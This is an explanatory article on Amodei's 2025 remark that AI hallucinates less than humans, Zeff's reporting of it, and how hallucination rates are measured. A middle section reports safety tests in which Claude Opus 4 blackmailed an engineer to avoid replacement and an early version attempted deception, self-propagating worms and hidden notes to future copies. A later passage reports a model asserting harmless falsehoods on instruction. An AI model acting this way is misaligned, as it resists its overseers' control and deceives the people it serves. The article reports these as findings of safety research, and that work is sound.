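# Maxwell Zeff's reporting on Dario Amodei's claims at Anthropic events

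## Who is Maxwell Zeff, and what was the event he reported from?

Maxwell Zeff is a journalist in San Francisco who covers the business of artificial intelligence. In May 2025, while writing for the technology news site TechCrunch, he reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had said AI models probably make things up less often than people do. Amodei made the remark to a group of reporters at Code with Claude, Anthropic's first conference for software developers.

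Zeff studied at the University of Massachusetts, interned at Connecticut Public Broadcasting and Bloomberg News, and covered AI for the tech site Gizmodo. TechCrunch hired him in July 2024 to write about consumer news and AI, according to Chris Roush of Talking Biz News, a site that tracks job moves in business journalism (Roush, 2024, *TechCrunch hires Zeff as a senior writer*). He was a senior reporter when he left at the end of October 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Zeff departs TechCrunch for new opportunity*). On 13 November, WIRED's executive editor, Brian Barrett, told staff in a memo that Zeff would start the following Monday as a senior writer on the business of AI (Roush, 2025, *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter*). Barrett wrote that Zeff had covered AI policy and content moderation at Gizmodo and had written some of Bloomberg's first stories on the Silicon Valley Bank crisis. He added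 that few people had delivered more scoops on the AI industry. Editors often praise new hires, but at least one of Zeff's TechCrunch stories, from April 2025, did prompt a run of coverage elsewhere.

What follows about his TechCrunch articles is second-hand: it comes from other outlets' accounts of them and from the documents he was reporting on.

### Anthropic, and two terms

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they worried that OpenAI was putting speed and scale ahead of safety, Goldman and Nolan wrote in *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet* (Fortune, 2025). It sells Claude, a family of AI models, mainly to businesses and professionals, many of whom use it to write code. Amodei, one of the founders, worked at Google and then at OpenAI, which he left at the end of 2020. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, he traced the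 company to the "scaling hypothesis," a belief he shared with his future co-founders that fairly simple algorithms get better at all kinds of cognitive tasks when given more computation and data.

A hallucination, in the AI sense, is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Anthropic's own lawyers provided an example the month before the conference, when the firm Latham & Watkins used Claude to format legal citations and Claude introduced errors that came to light in court. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a paper that recounts the episode, also collects objections to the word. One is that a hallucination is properly a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. Some writers would rather call the output "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to truth, because a text predictor does not assess whether its output is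 true. The word is still in common use, but it makes comparisons with people awkward. Someone who misremembers a date is not hallucinating in the medical sense, so the claim that AI hallucinates less than humans only makes sense if the word covers ordinary human error.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. A single system that could do legal and engineering work about as well as lawyers and engineers would be a good candidate. A program that only plays chess would not qualify, even if it beat every grandmaster.

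### Code with Claude

Anthropic (2025) announced the conference on 3 April as a one-day, hands-on event for developers and founders, to be held on 22 May at The Midway in San Francisco. People had to apply, and Anthropic's *Frequently asked questions* (2025) said that there were only 500 places and that the company would choose among applicants at random. Anthropic's online agenda (2025) lists an opening keynote from 9:30 to 11:00, with Amodei among six speakers, followed by a day of practical sessions, including an introduction to prompting, office hours with Anthropic staff, and talks by people from Netflix and Shopify on what they had built. Anthropic has since made the conference annual.

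Anthropic announced two models at the event, Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. Amodei opened by calling Opus 4 the best coding model in the world. Both are hybrid models, which can answer immediately or first work through intermediate steps, as reasoning models do. Anthropic's launch post emphasized coding and Opus 4's ability to work on one task for several hours. On SWE-bench, a fixed set of real software engineering problems used to score and compare models, Opus 4 scored 72.5% and Sonnet 4, at a fifth of the price, scored 72.7%.

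### The safety report

Anthropic published a safety report on the two models, called a system card or model card, the same day. Other companies did not always publish theirs promptly that spring. Goldman and Nolan pointed out that Google had published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one. Willison (2025) wrote in his blog post *System Card* that Anthropic's was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the card for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7.

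Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to a model as the potential for catastrophic harm rises. It released Opus 4 under Level 3, after releasing all its earlier models under Level 2. Level 3 requires stronger protection against theft of the model and against misuse, with weapons of mass destruction as the main concern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) states that the company had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the Level 3 threshold but could not rule it out, and describes the stricter safeguards as precautionary and provisional. Some coverage made the decision sound like a finding about the model. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, for example, reported that the company had classified Opus 4 at a level that means "significantly higher risk".

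The headlines came from a different chapter, the alignment assessment, Anthropic's first broad test of whether a model behaves in ways its makers do not want. In one group of trials, the testers cast Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the switch was having an affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values, Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs.

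Yet Anthropic also wrote that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. This is consistent with the 84% figure, which comes from a scenario the testers built to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% figure therefore doesn't show how often the model would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

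Anthropic had also hired an outside group, Apollo Research, to test an early version of Opus 4. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading AI model it had studied, and advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Among other things, it saw the model try to write self-propagating worms and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though it thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic attributed most of this to the early version's excessive deference to harmful instructions, a fault it had not yet corrected, and objected that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic still called the increase in this behavior over Claude Sonnet 3.7 dramatic.

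Despite all those pages, the table of contents has no entry for hallucination. A hallucination rate is the share of cases in which a model makes things up, and it always depends on which cases one counts. Anthropic's launch post didn't give one either, so a reporter who wanted to know the rate for these models had to ask.

### The briefing, and what other reporters took from it

Reporters had their chance to ask questions away from the main stage. The company prepares a keynote and chooses its speakers and subjects, and anyone can check what was said in this one against a transcript, Sozai's *Code with Claude Opening Keynote*. At a press briefing, reporters choose the questions and the executive answers on the spot. Often no public transcript follows, so the only public record of the exact words is what reporters choose to print. Anthropic's online agenda lists no press session. The evidence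 for one comes from news stories. Digital Watch's *Anthropic CEO warns of mass job losses from AI*, for example, attributes one of Amodei's remarks to a "press-only session" at the conference.

Amodei told the reporters that "everything humans do is eventually going to be done by AI systems", and news outlets quoted the remark differently. *Anthropic's Claude AI gets smarter* (Jammot, 2025), from the news agency AFP, ends the quotation with "This will happen." Digital Watch has "That is a constant. That will happen," and also includes what came just before, where Amodei conceded that using AI to assist workers instead of replacing them was a strategy for the short and medium term. The differences are small, but AFP's readers saw the prediction without that concession.

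AFP led with the new models and their misbehaviour in tests. Jammot quoted Apollo's list of sabotage attempts and mentioned that Opus 4 might report law-breaking users to the police. She expressed scepticism further down, calling Anthropic "no stranger to hyping up the prospects of AI" and recalling that Amodei had already pushed back his expected date for AGI to 2026 or 2027. She also reported his view that AI could bring strong growth along with a "huge amount of inequality".

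Axios ran at least two stories. *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) reported the launch as part of the contest with OpenAI and Google. For the other, on deception and blackmail, reporters pressed Anthropic's executives about the test results. The executives acknowledged the behaviour, said it deserved more study and insisted that the released model was safe. Jan Leike, who leads the company's safety work, said, "I think we ended up in a really good spot," but added that models gain the capabilities needed for deception as they improve in general. In a separate session, Amodei said that once models are powerful enough to threaten humanity, testing will not be enough, and their makers will have to understand their inner workings well enough to be certain they are safe. He did not think models had reached that point.

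Other outlets focused on the blackmail. In *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that the test was "fictional and highly contrived" but still took it as evidence that the model could reason its way to unethical strategies. BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* included a comment from Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher who lists Anthropic as his employer, that blackmail occurs in every frontier model. A few days later, Fortune (2025) suggested that Anthropic's openness could backfire by teaching rival companies to disclose less. A week after the launch, Digital Watch used the remark about "everything humans do" to support a story on job losses based mainly on a new Axios interview with Amodei.

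Zeff made hallucination the subject of his story. The two AFP reports, the two Axios stories and the BBC story do not mention it. *AI hallucinates less than humans despite persistent challenges*, a report by the Indian outlet Madhyamam, credits TechCrunch for the quotation and says it came in reply to a question at the briefing.

### Zeff's reporting that spring

The month before, in April 2025, Zeff had reported that OpenAI's new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated more than their predecessors, as InsideHook's *Do OpenAI's New Models Have a Hallucination Problem?* recounts. OpenAI had already published the finding in a system card describing its own tests, and on one of them o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1. But Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* credits TechCrunch with reporting it first, and Futurism credits TechCrunch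 with noticing that the result broke a trend, since each new model had until then hallucinated a little less than the last. Willison found the number interesting but doubted that it merited "dozens of headlines", given how little OpenAI had disclosed about the test. His complaint is reasonable about the coverage as a whole, but less so about Zeff's early report.

Also in April, Zeff covered an essay in which Amodei set a goal for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and argued that the work was urgent. Amodei wrote that the conventional wisdom for decades had been that such models were inscrutable "black boxes".

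On 22 May, Zeff reported on Claude Opus 4's blackmail in the fictional test. Many other reporters covered this too, because it was in the public safety report. Zeff got the remark about hallucination from the briefing, as it was not in any document.

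## What did Amodei say about AI errors, and how did Zeff report it?

At the briefing, TechCrunch asked Amodei about hallucination. "It really depends how you measure it," he said, "but I suspect that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans." He added that they do it "in more surprising ways." Gülen (2025) confirms that the question came from TechCrunch in *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do*, a piece for the technology site Dataconomy. Several outlets copied Amodei's whole sentence from Zeff's article, some changing "depends how" to "depends on how".

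Amodei hedges this sentence heavily. He makes the comparison depend on the choice of test without naming one, and he marks his claim as a guess with both "I suspect" and "probably". The concession at the end is arguably the most important part for anyone who uses these systems. People mostly make familiar kinds of mistakes. A tired clerk transposes two digits, for example, and whoever checks the work knows to look for that. A model could make fewer mistakes than the clerk and still do more damage if its mistakes turn up where nobody thinks to look.

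Amodei's larger point was that hallucination does not block the path to AGI. According to Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans*, a summary of Zeff's article, he observed that television presenters and politicians get things wrong too. In Madhyamam's version, he said that occasional mistakes should not count against an AI's overall intelligence. If people who often get things wrong still count as intelligent, then errors alone can't disqualify a machine, even if it makes slightly more of them than people do. His argument therefore hardly needs the comparison of error rates that became the news.

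Amodei did concede that it is a problem how confidently models present false information. A year later, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) made the same complaint at greater length, arguing that the tools might be hallucinating less but that their wrong answers come in polished, very confident language. Readers are more likely to miss a plausible but false citation, or an error in a mostly correct summary, than an obvious invention.

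### The headline

The headline of Zeff's *Anthropic CEO Claims AI Models Hallucinate Less Than Humans* (2025) leaves out all of the hedges. The business-news site PYMNTS reproduced the headline above a summary of the article on 26 May.

"Claims" does two jobs there. In news writing the word usually tells readers that the publication has not confirmed what follows, and may doubt it. That was fair, since Amodei had offered no data. But the word also makes him sound surer than he was. To claim something is to assert it, and Amodei had said only that he suspected it. "Suspects" would have been two letters longer and closer to the quotation, though it would have made a duller headline. (At many outlets editors write the headlines, so the choice may not have been Zeff's.)

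The headline also omits the condition about measurement and the clause about surprising errors, leaving a simple comparison in which AI does better than people. It gets the direction of Amodei's view right but overstates how strongly he held it. Readers who reached the quotation could correct for this, but much of the later coverage is closer to the headline than to the quotation.

### The counter-evidence

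Zeff challenged the remark. Together, the PYMNTS digest and Novyny.LIVE list four pieces of counter-evidence in his article: the views of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind; the court filing that Claude had got wrong; the lack of tests comparing models with people; and the uneven record of OpenAI's models.

Zeff added all of this as context. Hassabis spoke two days before Amodei. The lawyer's apology was a week old, and OpenAI had published its figures in February and April. The point about tests was Zeff's own, according to the digest. Neither account mentions anyone putting these points to Amodei at the briefing. Reporters routinely add context like this, and there is nothing wrong with it, but Novyny.LIVE's line that "other industry leaders consider the problem serious" could easily give the impression that Hassabis was answering Amodei.

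Hassabis's comments very probably come from an on-stage interview at Google's developer conference on 20 May, which Kantrowitz (2025) published as *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*. Asked why he still found the term AGI useful, Hassabis said he reserved it for a system that could do the range of things the best human minds have done, and named Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. He said today's systems fell short of that and were too inconsistent to count as fully general. He said anyone could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, such as a high-school math problem it couldn't solve or a basic game it couldn't play, while finding a flaw like that in a true AGI should take a team of experts a couple of months. He estimated that AGI was five to ten years away and thought it might need one or two more breakthroughs.

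According to the digest, Hassabis pointed to "hallucinations and factual errors", which is not quite what he said in that answer. His examples were failures of ability. A model that can't solve a math problem may state a wrong answer as fact, which is a hallucination, but it may also just give up. His objection bears on Amodei's larger point about AGI, where the two men do seem to differ, but it has little bearing on whether models or people make things up more often. A system could beat most people on average and still fail at something a schoolchild can do. That would be a good example of erring "in more surprising ways", so Hassabis's complaint is consistent with the part of Amodei's remark that the headline left out.

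#### The court filing

The citation error was the most embarrassing item for Anthropic. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO were suing the company over its use of song lyrics to train Claude. By spring 2025, they were arguing with Anthropic over how many records of Claude's conversations it had to hand over. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, submitted a declaration in favor of a fairly small sample, with a 25% margin of error. At a hearing on 13 May, the publishers' lawyers told the court that one of the articles she cited did not exist.

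The cited article did exist, but under a different title. Two days later, Dukanovic (2025), one of Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained the error in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A colleague had found the article, published in *The American Statistician*, through a Google search, and she had given Claude the link and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. It also introduced smaller errors elsewhere, such as changing "Windward Environmental" to "Lower Windward Environmental". Her team's manual check missed all of these errors, even though the reviewers had clicked on the link and read the article. She apologized and called it "an honest citation mistake and not a fabrication of authority."

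The publishers rejected that description. Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) argued that Claude had generated false information about at least three sources and that the court should exclude Chen's declaration. It cited a Minnesota case from January 2025 in which a judge threw out an expert's entire declaration because it cited nonexistent articles.

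The judge, Susan van Keulen, ruled on 23 May, the day after Amodei's remark. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) calls the false title and authors "a plain and simple AI hallucination". It finds the matter less serious than it first appeared, because a person had found the article and the link worked. Van Keulen was more troubled by the manual check, and could not see how a human reader had missed a completely different title. She struck one paragraph of Chen's declaration and wrote that the episode undermined the credibility of the rest. On the underlying dispute, she settled on a margin of error of about 11.3%, between the 25% Anthropic wanted and the publishers' 5%.

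Short accounts of the episode tend to make it sound worse than it was. Dyos (2025) reported in Fortune that the link, page numbers and year were correct, but the headline, *Lawyer admits ‘embarrassing’ mistake after Anthropic’s Claude made up a source*, suggests there was no source at all. Novyny.LIVE reported that Claude invented "names and sources".

The case is weak evidence about error rates, because it is a single incident and nobody has counted the citations that Claude formatted correctly for lawyers that month. It is better evidence about the kind of error Claude can make. A paralegal copying a citation from an open web page might misspell an author's name, but would be very unlikely to replace both authors with two people who had never written together. Several people also looked at the citation without noticing the error, so someone on Amodei's side could use the case almost as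 easily as a critic could.

#### Benchmarks and OpenAI's models

Zeff's most important observation of the four was that most hallucination tests compare models with other models rather than with people. This is a serious problem for the flat statement in the headline, but less of a problem for what Amodei actually said, because he began by admitting that the answer depends on how it is measured. Neither he nor his critics could point to a result that settled the matter, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that he was wrong.

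Two OpenAI system cards give hallucination rates for models but not for humans. The GPT-4.5 card, published in February (OpenAI, 2025), includes a set of questions about people, on which GPT-4.5 hallucinated 19% of the time and GPT-4o 52%. The card behind Zeff's April story on o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) uses the same kind of questions. If o3 hallucinated on a third of them, a reader still can't tell whether a person would have done better.

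Novyny.LIVE adds that researchers do not yet understand why the newer models got worse, but this is true only of o3. That model made more claims overall, so it got more right as well as more wrong, and OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to explain this. OpenAI had expected a poor result from o4-mini, because smaller models know less about the world. These results do not directly address Amodei's remark, which compared models with people at the time, because the models' error rate could rise and still be lower than the human one.

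Novyny.LIVE also cites Apollo Research's tests of Claude Opus 4 and writes that the researchers called for the product "to be discontinued". Apollo's advice applied only to an early version, and it was testing for deception, which is a different fault from getting an author's name wrong.

### How other outlets repeated the remark

The remark spread quickly, usually losing some of its hedging. Gülen's article, published the day after the briefing, reports it with three different levels of certainty. The headline says AI "might be" hallucinating less, the first sentence says Amodei stated that it does, and the second paragraph says he speculated. Novyny.LIVE's headline presents the suspicion as a flat statement by Anthropic as a whole, although the article includes "probably" further down.

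Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Anthropic's CEO Says The First Billion Dollar Company* applied Amodei's words to "the latest Claude family", though he had said "AI models". It kept "probably" and the part about surprising ways but dropped "I suspect". These changes turned a guess about the technology in general into something closer to a sales pitch for the products he had launched that day. TechRound, a British site, reported that the remark had "riled up some experts" and placed it in an interview rather than a press briefing. On Substack, wendywee's *Can’t help hallucinating* kept every hedge but ended the quotation before the part about surprising ways.

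Two accounts place the remark elsewhere. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reported that Amodei made the claim twice, at Code with Claude and at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. It quoted him at VivaTech as saying that people often say wrong things confidently, and described internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat people on factual quizzes.

The dates rule this out. Business Today last updated its article on 26 May, but an April press release gives the dates of the fair as 11 to 14 June, and the closing release is dated 14 June (VivaTech, 2025). The closing release names Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, among the speakers and does not mention Amodei, but it lists only a few of more than 450 people, so his absence proves little. Amodei did attend the fair in May 2024, according to a report carried by EMEA Tribune, and someone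 may have mixed up the years. Even that would not explain the quiz results, because Anthropic did not release Claude 3.5 until June 2024.

This error matters more than the others because a reader who trusted Business Today would think that Anthropic had already run the kind of test Zeff found missing, one in which people and Claude answered the same questions. Without a traceable source, neither the quiz results nor the VivaTech quotations should count as evidence for Amodei's claim.

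The other misplacement is less certain. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on AI productivity* reproduces a description of a video from the conference on 6 May 2026. According to the description, Amodei said at a press briefing there that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", and the rest of the quotation also matches his words from 2025. He could have repeated himself, but the description probably mixes in an account of the 2025 briefing, because it also calls the 2026 event Anthropic's first developer conference, although the first was held a year earlier.

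## Do AI models make things up less often than people?

The answer depends partly on how errors are measured, and Amodei said as much when he made his guess. An invented example shows how much the measure matters. Suppose a model and a person face the same 100 questions. The model gets 85 right and 10 wrong and declines to answer 5. The person gets 32 right and 8 wrong and declines to answer 60.

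The model answered 10% of all the questions wrongly and the person 8%, so the person does slightly better by this measure. But the person answered only 40 questions, and 8 of those answers, or 20%, were false, compared with 10.5% of the model's answers. A third measure is the share of misses, meaning questions that did not get a correct answer, in which a false answer was given. The model gave a false answer in 10 of its 15 misses, and the person in only 8 of 68.

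| Wrong answers as a share of | Model | Person | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions asked | 10% | 8% | Person |
| answers given | 10.5% | 20% | Model |
| questions not answered correctly | 67% | 12% | Person |

The ranking flips twice, although the answers are the same each time. None of the three rates is the "real" one. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer should look at the rate per answer given. The rate per miss is closer to a measure of bluffing, since it covers only the questions that weren't answered correctly. But it can look alarming even for a very good model. A model that got 98 questions right and guessed wrongly on the other two would have a rate of 100%.

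### The 2025 figures

The results behind Zeff's April 2025 story on OpenAI's reasoning models are a real example of the same problem. OpenAI's PersonQA test asks questions about people that are chosen to elicit hallucinations. OpenAI reported that o3 was right 59% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 33%. The smaller o4-mini was right 36% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 48%, while the older o1 was right 47% of the time and had a hallucination rate of 16%.

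OpenAI did not make clear what these are percentages of. It described the test as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", but o1's right and wrong shares add up to only 63%, and o3's to 92%. Most likely, both are shares of all the questions, and the models declined to answer the rest. If so, o1 declined 37% of the questions and o3 only 8%. Of the answers they gave, about 25% of o1's and 36% of o3's were wrong. That is still an increase, but much less than the doubling reported in headlines.

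This fits OpenAI's partial explanation that o3 makes more claims overall. Per hundred questions, o3 gave about 12 more right answers than o1 but 17 more wrong ones, though the questions o1 declined were presumably harder. OpenAI also chose the questions to provoke errors, so the 33% figure doesn't mean that a third of what o3 told people in ordinary use was false.

### Why models guess

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) argues that models learn to guess because training and scoring reward guessing more than declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

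OpenAI's account starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, none of it labeled true or false. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen the date once or never can't work it out. OpenAI compares this to training a program to sort pet photos by the animal's birthday, which would go badly however good the program was. The research paper *Why language models hallucinate* makes the point more formally by treating hallucinations as errors in binary classification. If a model can't separate true statements from false ones, it will sometimes produce false ones.

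OpenAI argues that later training fails to remove these false statements because of how models are scored. Most benchmarks count only right answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, but it has no chance if it answers "I don't know". Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that doesn't.

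If a test gives one point for a right answer, subtracts k points for a wrong one, and gives nothing for declining to answer, then a guess with a chance c of being right scores c − k(1 − c) points on average. That is more than zero only when c is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, there is an incentive to guess whenever the guess has any chance of being right. With a one-point penalty, that incentive exists only above 50% confidence, and with a nine-point penalty, only above 90%.

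OpenAI's example comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini two points higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

OpenAI proposes that the main benchmarks penalize confident errors more heavily than admissions of uncertainty. It thinks another specialized hallucination test would achieve little while hundreds of ordinary ones still reward guessing. It also argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer. Recognizing when to decline may even be easier for a weak model. One that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to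 estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

The account is persuasive about the incentive, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, which decides how to train its own models and can penalize guessing regardless of how public leaderboards are scored. The gpt-5-thinking-mini result suggests that OpenAI had already begun to do this. The 2026 figures show uneven progress since then.

### Current models

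The most useful independent figures come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its benchmark, which tests whether a model can recall facts and whether it declines to answer when it can't. The questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. The net score is the percentage of answers that are right minus the percentage that are wrong, with no penalty for declining. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all misses, which include declined questions and partly correct answers.

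That choice of rate has already caused confusion. An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview alongside an accuracy of 54%. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same total. If 88% is the rate per miss, the model gave wrong answers to about 40 questions in 100, and 54 minus 40 is close to the net score of 13 that the article also gives. So fewer than half of the model's answers were false, but a reader of the article would have thought nearly nine in ten were.

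When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The leading models have improved a great deal since. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The other rates for these two models can be estimated from these numbers if partly correct answers are counted as declined.

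| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong, per question asked | 22% | 5% |
| Wrong, per answer given | 24% | 7% |
| Wrong, per question not answered correctly | 69% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon made far fewer false statements by every count. The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 scores higher with no penalty, 68 to 59, but Gemini leads 54 to 46 when each wrong answer loses one point.

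However, a model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The lowest rate in the October version, 4%, belongs to another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is not among the top three by net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. In the earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A rate that low means that the model almost never gave a false answer to a question it couldn't get right, and a model that always said "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%.

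Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the general rankings, but a high general ranking is weak evidence of how often a model hallucinates. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts that model first with 65 points on an index that combines nine tests, only one of which is AA-Omniscience. In September, Fable 5.1 shared the lead on the same company's index even though it gave false answers to about a quarter of the questions in the version of AA-Omniscience then in use.

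Comparing these two models with their predecessors also shows that newer versions don't all change in the same direction. At the highest effort setting, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Since this rate leaves out right answers, it probably fell mostly because GPT-6 Astra more often declines to answer. The 92% is striking because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol well after publishing its argument against guessing.

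Anthropic's models moved the other way. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. OpenAI saw the same pattern with o3 more than a year earlier. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 more often complies with instructions to assert something false that seems harmless. That is an honesty problem, not hallucination in the usual sense, and a test of factual recall wouldn't detect it.

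An earlier Anthropic model was much more cautious. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the company's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview's answers on a multilingual test were 12.1% wrong and 55.2% "unsure". If the rest were right, the model answered about a third of the questions correctly. These results are close to those of the invented person at the start of this section and very different from those of the invented model. The card also treats "input hallucinations", which concern the material a user supplies, separately from false claims about the world, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

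The companies' own figures call for some caution. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance in cases flagged by users. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of items. Without that number, an outsider can't tell whether a small improvement is more than noise. Reuel and Hardy also described how companies can raise their scores by rerunning a test under different conditions.

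### Adding people to the comparison

All of these rates compare models only with other models, a limitation Zeff complained about in 2025. Testing Amodei's suspicion requires a human baseline, which is the score of people given the same task under the same conditions.

Some benchmarks do include human scores. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. Artificial Analysis gives the human scores as 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts, who could use the web. Even the experts got about a third of the questions wrong, which supports Amodei's general point that people err a lot. But a model that scored above 65% would only have shown that it was better at choosing the right option. Someone who knowingly guesses has not made anything up, and the score doesn't distinguish that person from someone who was sure of the answer.

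Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. This is evidence against treating the best models as interchangeable with skilled staff, but it is weak evidence about hallucination, because work can fall short without containing a false statement.

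A fair test of the claim would have to specify, among other things, which people the models are compared with. AA-Omniscience covers subjects from law to software, and hardly anyone knows both well. A lawyer would probably decline nearly all of the programming questions and give few false answers simply because they had answered so few. A panel of specialists, each answering in their own field, would get far more right and might also guess more.

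The scoring rule affects people too. Students guess on exams that don't penalize wrong answers, so a test that told only people to leave blanks when unsure would partly measure the effect of that instruction. Results would also depend heavily on whether people had time to look things up with a search engine and whether models could search the web. The graders would need a rule for hedged answers. "1987, I think, but check" is wrong if the year was 1988, but it is hardly a hallucination, because it isn't presented as fact.

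The choice of questions can also bias the result. PersonQA is designed to provoke hallucinations in models, and Artificial Analysis removed questions from its October version that had become too easy for them. A test built around models' weaknesses would favor people as heavily as a test of general knowledge across every subject and language would favor models.

In November 2025, six months after Amodei spoke, nearly every model on AA-Omniscience gave more wrong answers than right ones. Human scores aren't available for comparison, but a person who answered only when more likely right than wrong, and judged that correctly, would have gotten a smaller share of their answers wrong than nearly all of these models. That standard isn't demanding, so Amodei's suspicion was probably false for most models of the time on hard specialist questions answered from memory.

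This is much harder to say in late 2026. The invented person from the start of this section had rates of 8%, 20% and 12%. Fable 5.1 does worse on all three measures, and Gemini 4 Carbon does better on all three. Because that person isn't real, this doesn't show how often people make things up. But it shows that current models differ enough to change the answer, so it may no longer be useful to compare people with "AI models" in general.

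### How bad the errors are, and who notices

The seriousness of errors matters as well as their frequency. If a model makes half as many errors as a person but each one costs three times as much to correct, correcting the model's errors costs 50% more in total. A wrong birthday in a quiz and the false title in Anthropic's court filing would each count as one wrong answer, but the birthday is harmless, while the false title contributed to a judge's decision to strike part of the company's evidence.

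Some graders have begun to allow for this. In a benchmark of 120 legal tasks made with the legal AI company Harvey, Artificial Analysis checks each piece of work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a court or a client would react than the scoring on AA-Omniscience, where one right answer cancels out one wrong one.

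Amodei's remark about "surprising ways" matters most for whether anyone catches the error. Models can fail to show the doubt that people often show when they are guessing. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about, which a reader can't tell from the answer alone.

Asking a chatbot the same question more than once sometimes reveals that it is making up the answer. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three different wrong dates for his birthday. Anyone who saw all three answers would know that something was wrong. But most people ask only once, and repeating the question wouldn't expose a model that gave the same false title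 every time.

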